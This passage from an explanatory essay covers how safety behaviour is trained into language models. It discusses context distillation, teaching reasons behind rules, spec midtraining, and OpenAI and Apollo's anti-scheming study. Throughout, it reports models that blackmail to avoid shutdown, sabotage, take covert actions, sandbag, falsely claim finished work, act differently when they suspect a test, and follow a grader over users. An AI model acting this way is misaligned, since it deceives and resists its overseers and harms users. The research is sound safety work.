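| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

Every student did better than its teacher. That is good for a developer, but it means the students can't be faithful copies. The on-policy version of Llama-3.2-3B must have disagreed with its teacher on at least 13.6% of the texts. Ye and colleagues suggest that students in such experiments benefit from practising on training examples that the prompted model never gets. They also averaged each student's three best checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the test itself, which somewhat inflates the students' results.

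For Llama-3.2-3B, the prompt may have helped in large part by specifying the answer format. The model's score of 30.7% on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give its verdict in the required form. Training on fixed answers can teach a format well enough, and it worked as well as on-policy training for this model.

On-policy training did less damage to the student's other abilities. After the researchers distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 3-billion-parameter one, the on-policy student roughly kept its original score on medical questions and scored about 4 points higher than the student trained on fixed answers. Freezing the teacher also helped. Accuracy after distilling a medical prompt was 56.8% with a frozen teacher, compared with 50.0% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's.

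### Giving the prompt back

A student that has learned what a prompt says should gain little from seeing the prompt again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Returns* by distilling prompts into students on-policy and then giving the students the same prompts. They used 14 combinations of models and tasks, including the hate-speech task, medical questions, mathematics and two simple games. In 8 of the 14, the student did clearly worse with the prompt than without it.

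Llama-3.2-3B had the largest drop on the medical questions. Before training, the prompt raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%, but after training, the same prompt lowered the student's accuracy from 74.8% to 65.3%.

Averages hide many of the changes. On the hate-speech task, restoring the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by only about one point, from 73.3% to 72.2%. But it turned 5.4% of all verdicts from right to wrong and 4.3% from wrong to right, so the prompt changed the outcome for almost one text in ten. Wang and colleagues define harm as

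harm = P(wrong with the prompt | right without it),

which for this student is 7.4%. For the other three models it ranged from 4.8% to 7.5%. The mathematics and game results are less clear because the researchers sampled those answers at random, and two random answers to one question can differ without any change of prompt.

These results could mean that the student learned to produce the teacher's usual outputs without learning the procedure, so the written rules conflict with whatever it learned instead. But a student that had learned the procedure could also make mistakes when given the prompt, because distillation trained it only on requests without the prompt.

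Restoring the prompt may also apply its effect twice. If a safety prompt acts roughly like a fixed push towards caution, as some of the work on subliminal learning suggests, training may build that push into the weights, and restoring the prompt would add it again. A student just cautious enough to refuse Maria Keller's stalker but still help Weber's customer might refuse both with the policy restored. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by checking whether most of the changed verdicts become more cautious. The developer could also give the student an unrelated prompt of the same length as a control, since any unfamiliar text might change some of its answers.

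### Training the student to give the same answer both ways

Wang and colleagues' remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_distill + β × KL( pθ(y | x) ‖ pθ(y | C, x) ).

The first term is the usual on-policy loss. The second, weighted by β, is the KL divergence between the student's responses without the prompt and with it. Each update treats the responses without the prompt as fixed, so the second term changes only how the student behaves with the prompt. By Pinsker's inequality, restoring the prompt can change the probability of any outcome, such as a refusal, by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 would cap the change at 10 percentage points.

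This reduced harm in 12 of the 14 settings, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on medical questions with the prompt restored rose from 65.3% to 75.3%, and harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. On the hate-speech task, harm fell for all four models, to between 2.0% and 4.2%.

The remedy makes the student give the same answers with and without the policy in its prompt, but a student can do that by ignoring the prompt, even if it has learned nothing from the policy. In one of the games, a student won 73.4% of the time without hints and 86.5% with them. After anchoring, it won only 70.1% with hints, because the extra term had taught it to make less use of good advice. A student that ignores prompts would be a problem for a developer who may later rewrite the privacy policy and put the new version in the prompt.

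Low harm after anchoring is weaker evidence of learning than low harm without anchoring. Accuracy without the prompt is better evidence, and it rose slightly in most settings, so anchoring may also have helped the students learn. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Habits tied to one context

A student trained on another model's text can keep two sets of habits. Researchers trained several models on other models' answers to everyday chat requests, and some of the students then did much worse on hard mathematics, although the training set had little to do with mathematics. Answers from stronger models could also cause this drop. The students mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions and instruction following, which require less reasoning.

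The researchers then labeled each training example "mode A" or "mode B" in its system prompt. After training, the student reasoned as well as before under mode A and badly under mode B. It had learned the new habits only for the context in which they appeared. A little more training on chat answers the student had written before the experiment restored most of its mathematical ability. The researchers conclude that the student had kept its original ability but picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it was bad at using.

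Similarly, a student that learns to refuse from another model's answers might associate refusing with how the training prompts look, and return to its earlier behavior when a request looks different. That would fit the failures of students trained on answers alone, although these experiments measured reasoning, not refusals.

The damage seems to come more from training on text the model didn't write than from using fixed answers. In another test, models wrote their own training answers under an instruction to talk like a pirate, then trained on those answers without the instruction. This ordinary off-policy context distillation did little or no harm apart from a lower score on following instructions. But Han and colleagues' SFT students also trained on answers from their own network, and some lost much of their ability in mathematics. Using the student's own text evidently doesn't prevent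 damage when the rest of the training is harsh.

On-policy training lets a student learn from another model without copying its text. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a teacher that had learned safety during pretraining and a student of the same size with ordinary pretraining. The on-policy student came closest to the teacher's robustness and kept most of its general ability. Training on the teacher's responses sometimes left the student less robust than ordinary safety training did.

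### The requests are still the developer's choice

All these methods still correct the student only on requests that the developer chose, so a student trained on no requests from sole traders can go on refusing Weber's customers. In Han and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, for example, all the training jailbreaks were stories and role-plays, and the adaptive attacker started from examples of the same kind. The near-perfect defense is therefore weak evidence of how the student would handle ciphers or translated requests. The attack tests also contained no harmless role-play, so a student would pass them even if it refused everything framed as fiction, including a novelist's request for a scene with a con artist.

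The teacher's scores could help a developer find better requests to train on. The developer could have the student answer a large pool of real user messages and compare its first few tokens with the probabilities of a teacher that has the policy, which takes little computation. Large differences would identify the requests where the policy matters most and the student has not yet learned it. Some would concern people like Weber, if any of his customers were in the pool. The developer would still have to check the teacher's decisions on those requests before training on them, because the teacher is also most likely to be wrong on edge cases.

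## Training on the reasons behind the rule

A student sometimes gets a request that neither its training examples nor the wording of the rule settles. Suppose a user mentions that Jonas Weber has retired and asks for the address of his old workshop, which is also his home. The privacy rule permits help with finding businesses, and the training examples include dozens in which the teacher gives out a tradesman's address. The reason behind the rule is a better guide. The rule protects people who have not chosen to let strangers find them, and it makes an exception for traders because they have made that choice. Weber once made it too, but he has since closed his business, so a student trained on the reason would decline.

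Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, suggest that safety training often fails because it lacks this kind of information. Demonstrations of correct behavior leave open which principle the model should draw from them, especially if the principle is complex. They propose teaching the model the spec and the reasons for it before showing it any demonstrations.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of what this could change. For two explanations h₁ and h₂ of the same demonstrations D,

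P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [ P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂) ] × [ P(h₁) / P(h₂) ].

If both explanations predict the demonstrations equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the outcome depends on how plausible each explanation was beforehand. Stating the reasons can make one explanation more plausible in advance. Neural networks don't carry out this calculation exactly, but it helps make sense of several of the results below.

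### The agentic misalignment tests

Most of the evidence comes from a set of tests that Anthropic published in 2025. In the best-known scenario, a model works as a company's email agent and has a goal from its system prompt. It reads messages showing that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him to stop the shutdown. In other scenarios, the model can sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or leak company data. Researchers call such behavior agentic misalignment because the model does harm while acting on its own with tools.

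These tests differ greatly from the safety training that models had usually received. Nearly all the safety data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this gap largely caused the blackmail. Where the safety training didn't apply, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

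Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that its safety behavior was tied partly to the name, much as other student models' reasoning habits were tied to a "mode A" or "mode B" label.

### Correct actions with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to the three tests they used to measure misalignment. They generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, each of which gave the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Training on these transcripts only reduced the average rate of misalignment on the tests from 22% to 15%.

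The researchers then used context distillation, adding instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote its responses. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, avoid deception, and object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. They again kept only the transcripts with correct actions.

Training on these responses without the instructions cut the rate to about 3%. Both training sets showed only correct actions, and the results were similar when the researchers limited each set to 8,000 transcripts. The difference therefore came from what else the responses contained. In one response written without the instructions, the AI discusses its goals at length and dismisses sabotage in a single sentence. In one written with them, an AI that could falsify performance data lists its obligations, explains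 why the comparison it faces is unfair, and decides to raise the problem through proper channels. These explanations appeared in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the plain transcripts may also have taught the model little because they were so close to what it already wrote. Suppose a model acts correctly in 78% of the training scenarios, in line with the 22% failure rate on the tests, and trains on its own correct responses. Filtering divides the probability p of each correct response by 0.78. The divergence between the filtered distribution q and the original is then

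KL(q ‖ p) = log(1/0.78) ≈ 0.25

for an entire response, which may run to hundreds of tokens. The added instructions change the wording throughout, so training on those responses changes the model more. Part of the improvement from 15% to 3% may therefore reflect a larger correction and not the reasons as such.

One variant suggests that the size of the correction matters. The researchers wrote a "ruthless" system prompt that told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Misalignment fell more when they placed this prompt before well-behaved responses during training. The prompt makes bad behavior more likely, so training has to change the model more to produce good responses.

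### Advice about other people's dilemmas

A model trained on scenarios that imitate a test can learn to behave well on the test but not elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it then almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from the training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a training set in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses an earlier incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, suggests ways to speed up approvals, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

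| Training set for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct actions in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, written under added instructions | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the questions | about 3 million | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | about 3 million | 19% |

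The advice set performed as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size, and it did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior. The model in these conversations has no tools to misuse and faces no threat, so the student could not have learned a specific response to shutdown threats from this set.

The last two rows show that nearly all the improvement depended on the final step of the preparation, in which Claude rewrote the answers. Claude first wrote the questions, improved them, and answered them under a system prompt that encouraged responses in line with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. A new instance of Claude then reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match it more closely.

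The answers that gave 19% still came from a teacher with a prompt that the student never saw, so context distillation alone achieved very little here. A prompt helps only if it changes the answers in a way worth learning, and a general request to follow the constitution apparently did not. However, the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the explanation. Separating the two would require a set of answers with equally good advice and no explanation.

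### Reciting the document

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution more directly, by training models on documents about it before any chat training. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts discussing the constitution, as well as stories about AIs that act in line with it. The stories give the characters' reasons as well as their actions. In one set of experiments, training on a large collection of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

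Models learned the facts less well when the same content was presented as questions and answers. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, while chat training may also teach a model that the assistant makes things up when asked about this subject.

A model could learn to recite such a document without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that, among many experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values and blackmailed less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had internalized the content to some extent. But the models were also trained on different amounts of text, and more training could improve both recall and behavior without one leading to the other. The researchers also report that reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving the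 open-ended scores.

When researchers at Google DeepMind adapted these methods for Gemini 3 Flash, their early models could name the traits that the documents described but did not yet reliably show them in conversation.

The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", which Kutasov and colleagues interpreted as incomplete attachment to the Claude character. This gap remained after further training on answers that followed the constitution, and was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model might similarly explain how a privacy-conscious assistant would treat Weber's retirement, but still give out his address.

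Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. Their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and the researchers don't expect them to stop a model from gaming its rewards when training encourages it to. A score of 0% on the blackmail tests doesn't rule out harm in situations the tests don't cover. Most experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and other developers may get different results. The researchers also can't fully explain why documents work better than chats.

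### The same cheese, different values

Li and colleagues test the hypothesis about ambiguous demonstrations more directly. They call their method model spec midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations.

In a deliberately simple example, the demonstrations are conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect either a concern for affordability or a fondness for American culture. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explain the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explain them by attachment to America. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

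In terms of Bayes' rule, the demonstrations were identical and only the starting odds differed. But the documents could also have spread the values by themselves, with the cheese adding nothing. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated these possibilities by repeating the experiment on six models. For each model and value they computed

I = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese) − T(documents) + T(neither),

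where T is how strongly the model shows the value after each kind of training. If documents alone raise pro-American answers by 20 points, cheese alone has no effect, and both together also raise them by 20 points, then I is zero. A positive I means that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese.

Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could not be distinguished from zero. The largest effect was about 0.20, for affordability in Mistral's Nemo model, which showed no such effect for America. Llama showed the opposite, with an effect of 0.16 for America and none for affordability. Stated reasons can therefore change how a model interprets ambiguous examples, but the effect is small and hard to predict.

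### Less misalignment, and fewer examples

Li and colleagues found a much larger effect on agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec that explains why fear of termination can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models first on documents about this spec, then on ordinary conversations that followed it. They trained the comparison models on conversations with reasoning, as in the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, but not on the documents.

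Baines and colleagues later ran the tests again on the models that Li and colleagues had released.

| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-32B | Repeat test | Qwen3-32B | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Qwen2.5 still misbehaved about half the time without the documents, but rarely with them. For Qwen3, reasoning alone removed most of the misalignment, and adding the documents reduced it by only about three more percentage points in the repeat test.

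Li and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach comparable results, and Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many when the conversations included reasoning. With the largest sets of conversations, however, Qwen3 got close to zero misalignment with or without the documents. Enough demonstrations with reasoning can evidently match the results of training with the documents on this test, so for Qwen3 the documents mainly reduced the number of conversations needed. A harder test might still show a difference between the two approaches.

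### Rules, more rules and reasons

A developer with room for a longer spec could explain the existing rules or add more detailed ones. Explanations might help a model decide cases that the rules don't mention. Detailed rules cover more cases and leave less to interpretation.

Li and colleagues compared three specs based on the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and all three training sets were the same size. Explanations and subrules each reduced misalignment compared with the rules alone, so reasons are not the only way to narrow down what a student should learn.

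Training on the reasons had a clearer advantage against what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify doing harm.

| Policy misuse | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Training on bare rules had introduced this kind of reasoning, so learning a policy gave the models new ways to justify their behavior. DeepSeek-R1 similarly placed harmful requests in a less restricted category of the policy it was reading.

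The privacy rule shows why a reason might help. The man with photographs of his former partner's balcony could argue that she is not a private person to him because they lived together for years. A model that knows only the words "private person" might accept this. A subrule could exclude former partners, but the next user might be an estranged brother. If the model has learned that the rule exists to protect people from anyone they don't want to find them, neither argument works.

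The figures for policy misuse come from an analysis of the models' written reasoning, and a model that has read many explanations may have learned only to avoid reasoning that sounds like an excuse. But total misalignment also fell, which counts against the idea that the models took the same harmful actions and just worded their reasoning better.

### When a few examples point the other way

Reasons help most when the demonstrations agree with them. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when some demonstrations don't, using an invented world where models assign crews to trading voyages. One group of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 assignments where following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice.

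A model of about 110 billion weights, trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, followed it 90% of the time when the two motives later conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that favored profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

Bayes' rule predicts this kind of reversal. Odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the charter become 9 to 25 after only two examples that are each five times as likely under the profit motive. The actual model shifted more slowly, but the ambiguous examples still provided no evidence for the charter over the profit motive.

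A distilled training set can accidentally contain examples that contradict the developer's policy. For example, the teacher might give out a private address whenever the user claims to be a relative. If the filter misses these responses, the student will be trained on consistent evidence for a rule that differs from the policy.

Training on reasons about self-preservation gave a little protection against reversed demonstrations. When Baines and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5 experiment with 2% of the demonstrations reversed, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% in the model trained on the spec documents and from 44% to 65% in the model trained without them. With 20% reversed, training on the documents no longer kept misalignment below the original model's level.

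The documents also did little for rules that no demonstration covered. When the researchers demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, the large model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated text. For a 27-billion-weight model, the figures were 37% and 26%. This is weak evidence against teaching reasons, because the charter is largely a set of procedures. One clause disqualifies a crew that has already completed three voyages in a week, and a model could not work out that number from any general principle.

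Later training can also weaken the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), the advantage from documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on about 340 million tokens of fiction in which AIs choose the right action. After reasoning training, the model did no better on tests with tools than one trained without these documents. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This may be because their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's contained no safety training. OpenAI's documents also described scenarios rather than the content of a spec.

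### Reasons or a style of moral explanation

A student can learn the usual pattern of safety reasoning without using it to decide what to do, and the same could happen with long ethical explanations. The rewritten advice in *Teaching Claude Why* has a recognizable style, and students pick up style easily.

In an early experiment, Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification about everything, even "What is 1+1?". In another training set, many answers opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing those answers reduced such openings in the trained model from 26% to 20%.

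The same experiment also gives some evidence that style and behavior are separate. The model trained without the validating openings confirmed users' delusions about as often as the one trained on the full set, although the researchers had suspected that the openings caused this behavior. Both models confirmed delusions much less often than a model trained on neither version, so the improvement apparently came from other parts of the answers.

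Several of Anthropic's results are also hard to explain by style alone. The blackmail tests score what the model does, so a thoughtful email that threatens Kyle counts as a failure. Training on the advice set, which taught the model to discuss other people's problems, also changed what the model did when its own operation was at stake. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, models trained on the documents and then on conversations without reasoning did better than models trained on reasoning but not on the documents. The conversations used to train the better models contained no moral reasoning to copy, although the documents contained plenty of moral explanation.

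A learned style could still have caused some of the improvement. After training on the advice set, Claude's reasoning in the blackmail scenario typically went through five options and rejected threats as a violation of Kyle's privacy. Writing out this reasoning makes a blackmail email an unlikely continuation, even if the model would have sent one without it. Testing the same model with and without written reasoning would show how much of the improvement depends on it.

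A better control would keep the actions and change only the reasons. One student would train on correct decisions with the real reasons, and another on the same decisions with equally long and serious explanations based on irrelevant principles. For the privacy rule, the irrelevant explanations might justify every decision by the importance of accurate directories. If both students handled Weber's retirement equally well, the content of the reasons would have made no difference. The tests would also need harmless tasks, because an agent that has become too cautious to act would also avoid blackmail. Google DeepMind similarly had to distinguish models that declined to use a tool from models that could no longer use it.

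Training can also produce broad improvements without teaching reasons explicitly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and the gains extended beyond the subjects used in training. The Decoder, which contrasts this approach with Anthropic's, reports improvements on 44 of 53 evaluations. A student may therefore be able to infer something like the underlying values from sufficiently varied feedback.

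OpenAI has since shown interest in teaching models the values behind its principles. When it reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, it wrote that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the company has been exploring new training methods to help models learn these values, which explain why the spec's principles matter, and plans to share results later. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

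## Tests far from training and models that notice they are tested

A student that has learned a rule should follow it on tasks unlike any in its training set. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published a large-scale test of this. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* defines scheming as covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. Current models rarely do that in a sustained way, so the researchers instead counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task.

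OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes further training of two finished reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, by deliberative alignment, in which the student learns from reasoning that cites a specification it can no longer see. The specification was at most a page long, and an abridged version lists nine principles. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Four more tell the model to treat any pressure to break the first as a violation of OpenAI's mission, to report violations, to assume the worst when unsure, and to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. The remaining four, which are more general, tell it to share its reasoning and intentions with people, bring ambiguities to them, make no exceptions for unfamiliar situations, and accept no excuse such as the greater good.

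### One kind of training task and 26 tests

The training tasks covered a single kind of covert action. Each gave the model a job it couldn't finish without secretly breaking a rule, and the correct response was to stop and say so. A student could get full marks on such tasks by always refusing, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks that could be solved honestly. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, describes the added tasks in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. They serve the same purpose as requests for Jonas Weber's workshop would in a privacy set.

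The researchers kept the teacher's responses only if the model had both acted honestly and reasoned from the specification. In the reinforcement learning stage, they rewarded only actions.

Other researchers built the tests separately, using different methods. The 26 evaluations contained more than 180 environments and tested for behaviors including sabotage, cheating on coding tasks, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Some were set in software projects, others in companies or strategy games.

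| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |
| Reasoning mentions a test, o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Reasoning mentions a test, o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the students learned something broader than their training tasks. Learning only to stop when a rule blocks its job would not obviously keep a student from sandbagging. The students also usually cited the specification as their reason for acting honestly, even though it was no longer in the prompt. For o4-mini, the citation rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

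The researchers' counting method could have exaggerated the improvement. People read the reasoning behind every flagged action and confirmed the flag only if the model had explicitly written that it meant to deceive. The training also changed how the models write their reasoning, so a student might have kept deceiving without saying so. But Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double the figures from both before and after training, leaving their ratio about the same.

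Neither company's summary of the study reports how the original models performed with the specification in their prompt, which would show how much the instructions help without any training. The students may have done better than their prompted teacher because of the filtering, or a good prompt may have worked just as well.

### Ordinary chats and broken principles

Deception fell by about 55% in chats representative of conversations with real users, while covert actions fell by about 97% in the 26 evaluations. A typical failure in the chats was claiming to have fixed someone's code without having done so. OpenAI warns that it measured deception differently in the chats, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, and says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction in the chats was smaller.

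Still, a student that had learned never to deceive should have improved greatly on both. One possible explanation is that the test scenarios contain an obvious conflict between a goal and the truth, as the training tasks did. A request for a bug fix presents no such conflict, and the model may claim success out of habit without considering the rule. If so, the students learned to apply the specification when a situation looks like a dilemma. Anthropic's models showed a similar weakness when training on test-like scenarios failed to carry over to very different ones.

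In some of the few remaining covert actions, the student never mentioned the specification and reasoned as if it had never seen it. In others, it cited the ban on deception and then deceived anyway. Very rarely, it made up a principle, such as a version of the first rule that required lying. Evidently the student can cite a rule without obeying it, even after a filter that selected for both.

Hobbhahn suspects that reinforcement learning encourages motivated reasoning. Before the new training, o3 seemed strongly inclined to finish its tasks. Its reasoning also reflected a rule against lying, but sometimes included an argument that the present case was an exception. He presents this as an impression from reading transcripts, not a measured result.

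### When the student suspects a test

Two habits would produce the low rates in the evaluations. The student may have learned not to deceive, or it may have learned to be honest whenever a situation looks like a test of honesty. The second habit would do little to protect the people a safety rule is meant for. A student with that habit might refuse to identify the building in a former partner's photographs when the request reads like an exam question, but help when a real man sends six such photographs.

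Researchers call a model's suspicion that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The anti-scheming study counted it only when the model wrote plainly that it might be in a test of its honesty or alignment. By that measure, evaluation awareness about doubled in o3 and rose sixfold in o4-mini.

To test whether o3's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behavior, researchers edited its reasoning. When they removed mentions of a test and had the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they added mentions to reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Suspecting a test therefore makes o3 more honest, but still far from completely honest.

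These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the suspicion matters. Mentions of a test rose by 2.2 percentage points in o3. If each mention lowers the chance of a covert action by 11 points, the larger of the two measured effects, the additional mentions prevented about

0.022 × 11 ≈ 0.24 points

of covert actions, out of a total fall of 12.6. For o4-mini the same calculation gives about 0.5 of 8.4 points. So the suspicions that the models wrote down can explain only a small part of the improvement, and Hobbhahn also thinks it very unlikely that they explain all of it.

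The estimate leaves out suspicions the models didn't write down or expressed only vaguely, such as by remarking that the situation might be a simulation. If training taught the students to recognize a test without saying so, the true effect could be much larger, and editing the written reasoning would not reveal it.

Other training can raise awareness of being tested much more. In an experimental OpenAI run with reinforcement learning on capabilities and no safety training, mentions of a test rose from 2% to 20.6% on the same kind of evaluation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in 54% of cases by Apollo's strictest measure and 80% by the next strictest. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn says that, as he understands it, this came mostly from the model's alignment training. If a developer trains a student on artificial dilemmas and then tests it on similar ones,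 the student may have learned to recognize them as tests.

### A planted goal and more training

The researchers also wanted to know how the specification would affect a model that already had a bad goal. They first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a successor called "GPT-5", which appeared only in made-up scenarios. After this training, the model was also more likely to take covert actions unrelated to GPT-5.

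Anti-scheming training largely suppressed both the sabotage and the secrecy. In some of the remaining cases, the model reasoned that its principles ruled out covert sabotage, so it announced the sabotage beforehand, carried it out, and emailed people afterwards to tell them. This is some of the better evidence in the study for a learned rule. The students seem to have separated concealment from sabotage much as the specification does in its first principle, which forbids concealment. A model that had merely become cautious would probably have dropped the sabotage as well.

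With more effort, the researchers could still find cases where the model secretly sabotaged GPT-5. They also hadn't trained it to resist correction. A model that knew it was in training and wanted to keep its goal might behave well until training ended.

o4-mini followed the rule slightly less after further training on coding, which used more than 100 times as much compute as the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the 8.7% measured before the anti-scheming training, and its rate of citing the specification fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. The model treated the principles more as suggestions, and in several cases it wrote that being covert was bad but finishing the task came first.

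### Learning what the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a student can score well either by applying the policy or by working out what the grader rewards. Both kinds of student behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second habit reward-seeking and describes a way to detect it.

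Their method changes what the model believes about its grader. They fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers, according to which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of Python code and its users prefer another. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then give both copies ordinary coding tasks that mention neither preference and compute

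Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

R₁ is how often the first copy writes in a given style, having learned that the grader favors it and users don't. R₂ is how often the second copy does so, having learned that users favor it and the grader doesn't. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognize the statement as a test and answer accordingly.

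To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B: one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b already did before this training.

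They then applied it to four stages of o3's capability training, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a made-up European law. Its choices between the other three changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not complete its task without it.

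| Promises broken | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Δ, calculated from these rates | 0.7 | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late model correctly recalled that the developer's leadership treated any broken promise as a failure, but it reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and broke its promise anyway. A second test, about falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

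Because these models had no safety training, we can't tell from the results whether the anti-scheming students were following a rule or doing what they thought the grader would reward. A developer could find out by applying the same method to a student after the SFT stage of deliberative alignment and again after reinforcement learning. For the privacy rule, one set of documents would say that the grader rewards any complete answer while the developer wants private people protected, and the other set would reverse this. If the student gave out Maria Keller's address much more often after reading the first set than after reading the second, and this difference appeared only after reinforcement learning, that stage would have taught it to do what it thinks the grader rewards.

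### When reinforcement learning favors the grader

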